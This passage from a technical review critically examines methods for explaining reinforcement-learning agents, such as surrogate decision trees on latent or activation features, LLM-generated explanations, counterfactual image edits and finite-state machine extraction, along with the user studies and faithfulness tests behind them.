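Liu and colleagues interviewed 12 reinforcement-learning practitioners from four universities. Each saw saliency maps, a tree on pixels and latent traversals, all from Flappy Bird. The pixel tree appeared as "super-pixels," which are highlights on the pixels that its splits test. For each method, participants chose from a list of five things it might have captured:

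| Possible feature | Saliency map | Super-pixels | Latent traversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between bird and pillar | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Location of the bird | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Location of the pillar | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Relative position of bird and pillars | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| Shape of the pillar | 2 | 0 | 12 |

Liu and colleagues report that all 12 participants recognized the meaning of the latents, compared with seven for saliency maps and four for super-pixels, but the participants' answers support a weaker claim. Everyone chose distance, relative position and shape for the traversals, but seven also chose the bird's location and six the pillar's. Because six people chose the pillar's location and six didn't, at least half must have missed a correct answer or chosen an incorrect one, whatever the correct set was.

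The comparison with the other methods is also uneven. The slides about latents named the object in each slot, which narrowed the possible answers. For a saliency map, it isn't clear what a correct answer would be, since the map marks a region but not which property of it matters. Because the same 12 people judged every method, the gap between 12 and seven depends on five of them. If each of those five had been equally likely to do better with either method, all five would do better with the same one about 6 percent of the time. For super-pixels, the gap depends on eight people, and the chance is below 1 percent.

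Participants then ranked the three explanations. Ten put the latent tree first and two put the saliency map first, saying they preferred a more direct explanation. All 12 put the pixel tree last.

The interviewers did not tell participants which method was new, but the ranking question described the latent tree as having fewer than 100 nodes and the pixel tree as having more than 1,000. (With 62 leaves, the latent tree actually had 123 nodes.) Participants may therefore have preferred the latent tree because it was smaller, because its features were clearer, or both. Including either a pixel tree pruned to 62 leaves or the 204-leaf tree that CART grew on the same latents in the comparison would have separated these explanations.

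The study is therefore reasonable evidence that specialists can recognize a few well-chosen latents in a simple game. It doesn't show that they could do the same for all 48 latents, or for the crowded slots of Space Invaders. It also didn't require participants to use the tree to predict what the agent would do.

### Following a path through numbered features

Qian and colleagues did ask people to use a tree. Their 2026 study of ReShap had 50 participants, who received a tree for a Ms. Pac-Man agent and four sets of feature values. For each set, they had to work out which action the tree would choose. The second question gave these values:

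- Feature 2 = 6,187.522
- Feature 4 = 765.015
- Feature 12 = 6,892.513

The tree printed with the study can't answer this question. Its root tests feature 13, which none of the four questions includes. The questions do fit the tree that Qian and Zhao published in 2025, in an earlier study with 30 participants trained in reinforcement learning. On that tree, the second question works out as follows:

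1. Feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, so go left and choose action 7.

If participants used the older tree, their answers concern a surrogate fitted to 36 selected states, not the ReShap surrogate fitted to full episodes.

Qian and colleagues recorded accuracy, response time and a trust rating from 1 to 5. They present the results in charts and don't state average scores or times in the text. They conclude that ReShap preserves human comprehensibility and trust, but the study had no comparison group that received a different explanation or none. They also planned to have people watch clips of the agent and the surrogate and rate their trust in each, but the only rating among the measures they list is of the tree.

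Even perfect accuracy on these questions would show little about understanding. Replacing "feature 12" with a nonsense word throughout the tree and the questions would leave every correct answer the same. A participant could answer all four questions correctly without knowing that the numbers came from Ms. Pac-Man. Accuracy also meant agreement with the tree, so a participant could score 100 percent even if the tree often disagreed with the agent.

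Tracing is still a useful skill to test, because a tree that people can't follow is no use as an explanation. But a reader who understands the rule should also be able to look at a new frame, judge which side of each threshold it falls on and predict the action. When a split uses an unnamed feature, the reader can't tell which side the frame falls on without running the encoder.

The trust ratings have a similar weakness. Trust is desirable only if it rises and falls with the tree's reliability, and a single rating of a single tree can't show whether it does.

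### From a path to a reason

People who explain an agent's action often mention what the agent will do next. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a preliminary study in which 30 people wrote 240 explanations of agents playing StarCraft II. References to time, including future actions, were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and the features of the game. A path through a tree contains only current conditions, so the researchers added two other components:

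- A surrogate tree supplies the conditions behind the current action.
- A causal graph, drawn by hand, links actions to their effects and to the agent's goals. The method uses it to drop conditions that have no causal connection to the action.
- A recurrent neural network, a type of network that processes sequences, predicts the *distal action*, a later action that the current one makes possible.

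A template then turns the results into a sentence. For example, the agent trains marines because it has fewer than the optimal 18 units, and training more will let it attack, with the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

The method can also explain why the agent did not take some other action. It starts with the split nearest the leaf, moves the state's value for that feature just across the threshold, and checks which action the tree chooses. In one example, lowering the number of barracks from 3 to 1.99 makes the tree switch to building barracks. Readers can understand this change because they know what barracks are, but they would learn almost nothing from a change between 0.75 and 0.70 on Z3,4.

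To keep explanations short, the researchers limited the tree to as many leaves as there were actions. In the main StarCraft task, the tree had at most four rules but still predicted the agent's action 97.4 percent of the time. In LunarLander, an equally small tree reached only 72.8 percent. In more than a quarter of states there, sentences based on the tree would give reasons for an action the agent did not choose, even if they sounded natural.

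In the main study, 90 people watched agents in three specially designed StarCraft scenarios. Each person had no explanation in one scenario, a causal explanation without the tree or the future action in another, and a distal explanation in the third. They then watched new clips and answered four questions per scenario. In the first two scenarios, they predicted the agent's next action. In the collaborative one, they chose what they themselves should do next to help the agent. The shares of correct answers were:

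| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations clearly beat no explanation in all three scenarios, but their lead over causal explanations was statistically significant only in the collaborative one. Satisfaction ratings followed much the same pattern. In the collaborative scenario, 42 percent gave distal explanations the top score for understanding, compared with 19 percent for causal explanations.

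The collaborative result may come more from the predicted future action than from the tree, since knowing what the agent is preparing to do helps a person work out how to help. The study had no group that received only the tree's path, so it can't show how much the tree contributed.

These participants had to apply what they had learned to new situations, which tests understanding much better than tracing a path does. But the features were quantities like the number of barracks. The researchers acknowledge that drawing the causal graph by hand may be infeasible in larger domains, and with latent features someone would first have to name every node.

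### Giving the path to a language model

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, replace the template with a large language model. They use DAgger to fit a tree to the agent and extract the path for the state in question. They put this path into a prompt with a task description and some examples, and the language model writes the explanation.

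Their main test is a search-and-rescue game on a grid, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Suppose the engineer moves east, past visible rubble and toward an unexplored room. The engineer is probably exploring first if the path tests only whether rooms are unexplored, and probably heading for rubble to clear if it tests for rubble. The names of the features on the path therefore help to distinguish two explanations of the same move.

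The path made a large difference when the language model's default guess was wrong. In ambiguous states where the agent put exploration first, GPT-4 identified the agent's strategy in 18 of 20 cases when given the path. It identified the strategy in none of them when given examples of the agent's behavior instead, or no behavioral information. Without the path, its explanations usually described an agent trying to clear rubble and rescue people immediately.

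However, a path covers only the current decision. When the agent was following the rescue strategy and was about to complete a short-term goal, GPT-4 predicted its next action correctly in 40 percent of cases when given the path and 75 percent when given examples of behavior.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 29 people to predict the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct answer were about four times as high with the language model's explanation as with none, and about 18 times as high as with a template that simply put the path into words. If half the answers had been correct without an explanation, the fourfold increase in odds would mean 80 percent were correct with the language model's. The two ratios suggest that people did worse with the template than with no explanation. Being able to read every condition on a path may therefore not be enough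 to work out the agent's goal.

The agents in these tests followed hand-written rules, which made it possible to check the explanations against the agents' actual intentions. Neural agents may have strategies that are harder to describe in a sentence. Participants did not reliably notice *hallucinations*, false statements that a language model presents as fact. Some preferred explanations that did not match the agent's strategy, reasoning that those explanations could be valid for another agent.

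### When the features have no reliable names

Zhang and colleagues say their method needs structured inputs and can't work directly on images, and they suggest a feature extractor as one solution. An encoder would provide a short list of numbers, but the language model would still need a description of what each number means.

Without that knowledge, a language model can end up just repeating the tree's path in a sentence. Qian and colleagues prompt one to turn the numerical logic into a reason specific to the game. For the Ms. Pac-Man agent, the resulting explanation is that it took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs. The explanation doesn't mention ghosts, pellets or walls.

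The explanation also contains a mistake about the agent's certainty. In the leaf that the example reaches, the agent took action 7 in 99.7 percent of the recorded states, and the language model describes the agent as highly certain. But the percentage measures how consistently the agent acted across those states, and an agent can take the same action every time even if it rates another almost as highly.

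A wrong name for a feature could be worse than no name. If someone wrongly decides from a few images that feature 13 is the distance to the nearest ghost, a language model can then write that Pac-Man turned left to escape. That explanation would sound better than one about feature 13, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that readers might not notice the error. Names can also become outdated, because a non-identifiable encoder may learn different latents when retrained.

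For some games, a researcher can check a latent's name against object positions read from the game's memory. If a latent is named "distance to a ghost", it should rise and fall with the true distance across many frames, including frames near the tree's threshold. It should also stay nearly constant when other things change and the distance doesn't. If a latent fails these tests, the explanation should refer to it by number instead of by name, even if the sentence is harder to read.

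## Does a faithful tree show why the agent acted?

A tree can give the wrong reasons for an agent's actions even if every feature is named correctly and the tree picks the agent's action in every recorded state. Suppose a game draws a shadow directly below the ball, and the agent's network responds only to the ball. The two always have the same horizontal position, so splitting on either one works equally well for CART. If the tree splits on the shadow, it will match the agent's actions, but a reader will wrongly conclude that the agent follows the shadow. More recorded play would not reveal the mistake. Someone would have to move the shadow, leave the ball in place, and check whether the agent's action changed.

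Sieusahai and Guzdial call this getting the right answer for the wrong reason. They add that comparing the two models directly can't rule it out, because nobody can match the nodes of a tree with the weights of a network. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) similarly describes a tree's path only as rules the agent "may" have reasoned with. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes why an action would be a good idea from why the agent chose it. A causal model of the game can explain only the first. A surrogate tree comes closer to explaining the agent's choice because it imitates the agent, but it can still give the wrong reason, as in the shadow example.

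Latent features make it even harder to tell from the tree why the agent acted. In RAMi, the agent's network computes an advantage from the frame, while the surrogate uses IMONet's encoder to turn the frame into 48 latents, which it then passes to the tree. The encoder is trained without the agent's advantages and shares no weights with the agent's network. A split on the distance between bird and pillar therefore means that this distance helps predict the advantage, but the agent's network might never compute it and might respond instead to the strip of sky above the bird. How the encoder computes the latents is also unexplained.

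### Atari agents that can play without the screen

An agent's reasons for acting may have even less to do with the game than a tree suggests. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, studied agents whose memory is a list of 32 numbers that the network updates at every step. They turned each agent into a *Moore machine*, a chart with a finite number of memory states. Each state specifies an action, and the next observation determines which state follows.

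Their method has four steps:

1. Train two autoencoders, one on the agent's memory and one on its image features, that allow only the values −1, 0 and 1 in their middle layers. Insert them into the agent, so that its memory and observations become discrete.
2. Let this version play, and draw an arrow for every change of memory state that occurs.
3. Find the *decision points*, the states from which different observations lead to different next states.
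4. At each decision point, remove the least-used branch, send the machine down the most-used one instead, and play again. If the score drops, put the branch back.

The seven Atari games had no randomness. With the smaller of two autoencoder sizes, the machines looked like this before the fourth step, which Danesh and colleagues call functional pruning:

| Game | Memory states | Decision points | Score |
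|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 100 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 3,060 |
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 46 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 1,820 |

After pruning, every machine had zero decision points and the same score as before. Each was now an *open-loop* policy, a fixed sequence of moves that does not depend on the screen. The larger autoencoders gave the same result, except that the score in Ms. Pac-Man rose by 20 points. A second set of agents, trained with a newer algorithm called R2D2, also gave the same result, scoring about 51,000 in Space Invaders.

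In Pong, an observer could easily misread such an agent. With the larger autoencoders, the simplified machine had one decision point, which it reached once per round. The ball started in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each. Removing all but one of the routines did not lower the score. When Danesh and colleagues computed which pixels decided the branch, they found the ball and the tips of the paddles, which would suggest to most people that the agent was tracking the ball. A surrogate tree fitted to this agent could easily split on the ball's position too, and its reader would make the same mistake.

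A machine contains only the transitions that occurred in recorded play. If neither the game nor the agent makes random choices, every episode is identical, and the same observation always follows each memory state. The Boxing machine had 1,274 states, 1,270 observations and no branches even before pruning, as a recording of one fixed match would. The original network might still have thrown a different punch if the opponent had moved. The study therefore shows that these scores didn't require any reaction to the screen, but not how the networks would have reacted to new screens.

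In the control tasks, where episodes varied, observations mattered more. The Cart Pole machine kept two decision points, both influenced mainly by the pole's velocity. In LunarLander, pruning left 184 decision points with one pair of autoencoders and 230 with the other.

### What agreement means when episodes repeat

Suppose an agent plays a memorized sequence of 1,000 moves and ignores the screen. A tree that receives the positions of objects, such as the ball, can still predict each move, because the positions differ from step to step and so identify the step. Its agreement with the agent can reach 100 percent on the recorded episode and on a new one, since the two episodes are identical. But none of its rules about the ball would explain why the agent acted, because the agent never used the ball's position.

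Unlike this agent, the Atari agents in Sieusahai and Guzdial's agreement tests have no long-term memory, so they have to use something in the last few frames to choose a move. But they too can use the frames only to recognize a familiar moment and repeat the move that worked there before. When games vary only by a short wait at the start, high agreement between the tree and the agent can't distinguish this from responding to what is happening in the game.

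Sticky actions, which replace the agent's choice with its previous action a quarter of the time, make a memorized sequence much less useful. If a sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that the game carries out all 20 changes on time is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. The memorized moves soon stop fitting the situation, so an agent that scores well must respond to what it sees. A tree that agrees with the agent on new episodes must then use features related to that response. It may still use the shadow instead of the ball, because sticky actions don't separate features that always move together.

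The agent may also have no general rule to find. When Danesh and colleagues tried randomized Atari games, the finite-state machines they extracted from the agents were too large to analyze, and different episodes mostly passed through different memory states. They suggest that their method may be inadequate for such games, or that the agents may have stored many fixed routines and pick whichever best matches the current screen. A short tree could describe such a policy only roughly.

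### Swapping features and querying the agent

Agreement compares the tree and the agent on the same undisturbed frames. A stronger test changes the features the surrogate relies on and checks whether the agent responds. Sieusahai and Guzdial ran such a test on the same 13 Atari games, replacing the single tree with an ensemble of 100 trees:

1. Rank the sprites in a frame by their Shapley values for the surrogate's prediction, and select the top 10 percent.
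2. In each of the 100 trees, follow the splits three levels deep to divide the recorded states into eight groups, and draw one state from each group. This gives 800 candidate states.
3. For each candidate, replace the values of the selected sprites with their values in that state.
4. Keep the replacement that most reduces the surrogate's support for its original action.
5. Give the altered state to the agent and record whether its action changes.

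The first four steps don't involve the agent, so the search cannot look for frames that confuse it. The agent's action changed in 72 percent of cases on average. The rate was lowest in Asterix (40.6 percent), Gopher (46.8) and Atlantis (54.8), and highest in Breakout (92.5), Pong (92.8) and Ms. Pac-Man (94.6). Sieusahai and Guzdial interpret this as strong average alignment between the surrogate's decisions and the agent's, although they compare the evidence to a correlation.

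The experiment has no control that swaps randomly chosen sprites, so we don't know how often the agent changes its action after any disturbance of the same size. As a rough guide, if an agent takes four actions equally often, replacing its frame with an unrelated one will change its action 75 percent of the time. With three actions, the figure is 67 percent. An average of 72 percent is therefore about what one might see if the swaps had simply put the agent in a different situation. That can easily happen, because the selected sprites can include the player's own character, and any competent agent acts differently when its character is somewhere else.

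The rates are also almost unrelated to how often the tree agrees with the agent, with a correlation of about −0.1 across all 13 games. In Boxing, the single tree matched the agent in only 74.1 percent of states in cross-validation, but the swaps changed the agent's action in 86.0 percent of cases. In Asterix, the figures were 95.7 and 40.6 percent. The correlation may be weak because the swap test mostly measures how sensitive each agent is to disturbance.

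The test has other weaknesses as evidence about a readable tree. It examines the reasons behind the ensemble's predictions, and an ensemble of 100 trees is too large for a person to read. Sieusahai and Guzdial expect the single tree to behave similarly because it performed about as well in the agreement tests, but two models can agree with the agent equally often for different reasons, which is the problem the test is meant to address. They also count any change of action as a success, even if the agent doesn't switch to the action that the surrogate now predicts. They do not explain how they turned the swapped features, some of which are velocities, back into the stack of frames that the agent needs.

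The test can expose features that matter to the surrogate and not to the agent, but it misses features that the agent uses and the surrogate ignores. One could find those by altering the sprites that the tree never tests and checking whether the agent's action changes.

### Do independent latents rule out confounders?

Liu and colleagues go further and interpret the splits in RAMi's tree as causes. The obstacle to such a reading is usually a *confounder*, a third factor that influences two variables and so makes them move together even though neither affects the other. Their argument has three steps:

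1. The VAE describes a frame with independent latents.
2. If two latents are independent, no confounder connects them.
3. A split on a latent therefore captures a causal relation with the advantage, in the context set by the earlier splits on the path.

For example, they state that the condition on Z3,4 in the Flappy Bird rule for "down" is causally related to the advantage of 0.23 that the rule predicts.

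The first step is mistaken because independence is an assumption of the model's prior, not a property of the data. Latents can depart from the prior during training whenever better reconstructions make up for the penalty. The tree's latents come from frames the agent visited, and the agent's skill creates correlations among them. A good Flappy Bird player flies high when the gap is high and low when it is low, so a latent for the bird's height and one for the gap's height would be strongly correlated. An encoder could avoid this by recording the gap's height and the bird's distance from it, but those two are also correlated if the agent tends to fly nearer the top of low gaps.

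IMONet's prior makes the latents independent given the action and the reward, but they can still be correlated overall. Suppose two latents are independent for each action, and both average +1 when the action is "up" and −1 when it is "down," with a variance of 1 in each case. If the agent takes the two actions equally often, the latents have a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2 each across all frames, so their correlation is 0.5. Liu and colleagues could have computed the correlations between latents in their recorded play, but they do not report them.

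A split on Z3,1 has a causal meaning only if no confounder affects both Z3,1 and the advantage. The second step relies on independence between Z3,1 and the other latents, which doesn't rule out a confounder that the encoder may have left out. For example, a bird close to the upper pillar has often just flapped, so it is also rising, but a single frame doesn't show its speed. If the agent sees several frames and responds to the speed, the tree will attribute the effect of speed to distance. Liu and colleagues say that the latents capture complete information about the state, which would rule out this problem, but an encoder trained to reconstruct frames can drop details that the agent needs.

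The third step has another problem, which better latents would not fix. The agent never receives the latents. It computes the advantage from the frame, and the encoder computes the latents from the same frame, so the frame is a common cause of both. Deleting the encoder would not change any of the agent's actions. A causal claim about a latent makes sense only if it refers to whatever the latent represents in the frame, and testing that claim means changing the frame.

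### Setting one latent to zero

Liu and colleagues do change the picture, in what they call a counterfactual analysis. They write the operation as do(Z3,1 = 0), where "do" is the standard notation for setting a variable by force instead of observing it:

1. Take the latents of the recorded states and set Z3,1 to 0 in all of them.
2. Decode the altered latents into new images.
3. Give the images to the agent and compute its advantages.
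4. Construct the tree's predictions again with the same splits as before, leaving out those on Z3,1.
5. Compare the predictions before and after.

On the example path, the prediction falls from 0.23 to 0.11. This is better evidence than the split alone because the third step runs the agent on images in which the feature has changed. If the tree had split on a shadow that the agent ignores, redrawing the shadow would not change the agent's advantages.

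However, the published comparison is between two predictions of the tree. Liu and colleagues do not give the agent's own average advantage before and after the change, and at least three things could contribute to the drop:

- The agent may respond to the distance between bird and pillar, as they conclude.
- The agent may respond to flaws in the decoded images. Decoding the latents *without* changing Z3,1 and querying the agent on the result would show how much of the drop comes from this.
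- Removing the splits on Z3,1 puts states together that the tree used to keep apart. If a leaf with an average of 0.23 merges with an equally large group averaging −0.01, the new average is 0.11, even if the agent's response to every state is the same as before.

The drop of 0.12 is also slightly smaller than the tree's typical error in this game, 0.134. An average over many states can be more precise than a single prediction, but the example includes no margin of error and covers only one latent on one path. Repeating the procedure for every latent that the tree tests would give much more evidence about the tree as a whole.

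Flaws in the images are a serious concern because the agent has learned only from real frames. Changing one latent and holding the rest fixed can put the bird inside a pillar, or draw half a bird. The agent will still return an advantage, but that advantage describes how the network behaves on impossible images. Danesh and colleagues mention the same criticism of saliency maps that blur or hide parts of the screen. This would be much less of a problem if the latents were independent in the agent's play, because every combination of their values could then occur. The correlations that undermine the causal argument therefore also make testing it this way less reliable.

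### Counterfactuals from a jointly trained VAE

In *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) measured how often decoded scenes contain mistakes. They generated scenes partway between pairs of real ones from a StarCraft II task and labeled them by hand. About a third of the scenes in their test set had mistakes, such as partly drawn units or two copies of a building that should be unique.

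Their VAE has extra outputs. Besides reconstructing the scene, it predicts three quantities that come from the agent:

- *Value* is the agent's estimate of its future reward.
- *Confidence* depends on how far its action probabilities concentrate on a few actions.
- *Riskiness* is the gap between the best and the worst outcome of its possible actions.

One network learns to reconstruct the picture and to predict the agent's assessment of it, so the latents have to hold information about both. To find out what would make the agent rate a situation more highly, the method adjusts the latents until the predicted value rises enough, then decodes the result into a new scene. In one example, the new scene contained an extra target for the agent to capture.

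Yeh and colleagues tried two ways of adjusting the latents. The gradient method moves them in the direction that changes the predicted outcome fastest. Interpolation moves them toward the most similar recorded scene that has the desired outcome, and stops as soon as the prediction changes enough. Both methods then shift the latents toward scenes that the VAE can reproduce well, since a VAE tends to "correct" a strange scene when it encodes and decodes it again. The table compares the joint VAE with one that they trained only on reconstruction before adding the predictors. Each row covers 600 queries in the StarCraft task.

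| Method and training | Scenes flagged as anomalous | Queries with a valid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, joint | 46 | 97% |
| Gradient, reconstruction only | 107 | 81% |
| Interpolation, joint | 4 | 67% |
| Interpolation, reconstruction only | 69 | 44% |

Joint training more than halved the number of anomalous scenes with the gradient method and nearly eliminated them with interpolation. This suggests that RAMi's encoder, which learns to reconstruct frames without the agent's advantages, is a poor choice for generating altered frames. The comparison covers one task, though, and uses scenes made of map layers instead of ordinary images.

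Using only real scenes would avoid the plausibility problem, but real scenes differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference mattered to the agent. The nearest recorded scene with the desired outcome differed from the original by 1,746 on average, on a scale where each changed category counts as 1, compared with 83 for the gradient method with joint training.

Yeh and colleagues do not run the agent on the new scenes, a weakness that RAMi's method doesn't have. This is partly because they designed their method for cases in which the agent isn't available for experiments. Instead, a scene counts as "valid" in the table if the output of the VAE's own predictor changes enough. The gradient method searches for latents that change this output, so it may find some for which the predictor is wrong about the agent. RAMi's third step would catch such errors, and Yeh and colleagues' anomaly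 check would catch many of the bad images that RAMi may be giving its agent. Researchers could combine the two methods for any agent they can query.

### Trees on the agent's own activations

Another option is to drop the separate encoder and build the tree on the agent's *activations*, the numbers its network computes on the way to an action. Qian and colleagues' Atari trees, which split on 16 features from a convolutional network, do this if that network is the agent's own. With this approach, the tree's features come from a layer the agent uses to choose its action. A researcher can also test a split without decoding an image, by moving one activation across the tree's threshold and letting the rest of the agent's network compute the action.

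The shadow problem can still occur inside the network. Two activations may rise and fall together in all the recorded play while only one affects the action, and CART may split on the one that doesn't. The tree doesn't show this, so the intervention is still necessary. But changing a single activation can produce a combination that never occurs in play, just as changing a single latent can produce an impossible picture.

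Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*, use trees in the opposite direction, to predict the response of each neuron in a small control network from the true state of the environment. They fit one tree per neuron, and each path lists conditions under which the neuron responds in a certain way. They hope to find neurons that each handle one part of a task, such as a walking robot's recovery from a slip. A second model infers the path from the neuron's response, so an observer without access to the true state can interpret the neuron while the robot runs. This inference is ambiguous if a neuron gives the same response in two different situations, and they measure how often the recovered conditions are true.

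Their trees describe what happens inside the agent, which a tree fitted only to its actions cannot do. But a path shows when a neuron responds, not how the response affects the action. The method also needs a list of named quantities for the state, so an agent that plays from pixels would again need a source of features.

Single neurons are harder to interpret in larger networks. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a robot's network represents far more quantities than a layer has activations. Each activation therefore mixes parts of many quantities, and a single quantity, such as the gripper's action, is spread over several activations. A tree that splits on one activation would test a mixture of quantities.

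A *sparse autoencoder* is designed to separate the mixture. Unlike a VAE, which compresses its input, it turns the activations into a longer list of numbers, and training pushes almost all of them to zero for any given frame. A layer with 500 activations might become a list of 4,000 features, of which 30 are active at once. A decoder rebuilds the original activations from those few. The loss is low when each feature follows one quantity, because a single active feature can then represent that quantity wherever it appears. Such features suit a decision tree because a split can test whether a feature is active.

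*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this to agents for a game in which each move involves a shape and a bucket. A second output predicts the agent's action scores from the same sparse features, which encourages the autoencoder to keep what matters for the choice. Replacing that output with a tree would give a surrogate built on the agent's own sparse features. The study compares features with human concepts by *precision*, which is how often the concept applies when the feature is active. A feature that is active in only 10 of 1,000 moves involving a circle, and in no other moves, has 100 percent precision for "circle" but misses 99 percent of the cases. The study therefore also examines how many of a concept's cases the precise features cover.

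Precision only measures how a feature correlates with a concept. A feature that is always active when the agent picks a circle could be a by-product of the choice and have no influence on it. Switching the feature off would show whether it affects the agent's action, provided that the researcher first checks how often the action changes when the autoencoder reconstructs the activations with every feature left unchanged.

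Sparse features may also be harder to interpret in agents than in language models, where much of the research on them has taken place. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that a language model's internal states are relatively easy to inspect and validate because its outputs are words, and that a robot policy lacks this advantage. The policy's internal states need not correspond to clean concepts that carry over across tasks, so researchers shouldn't assume that its sparse features will be perfectly disentangled. A tree built on these features could follow the agent's computation closely even if nobody could say what the features represent.
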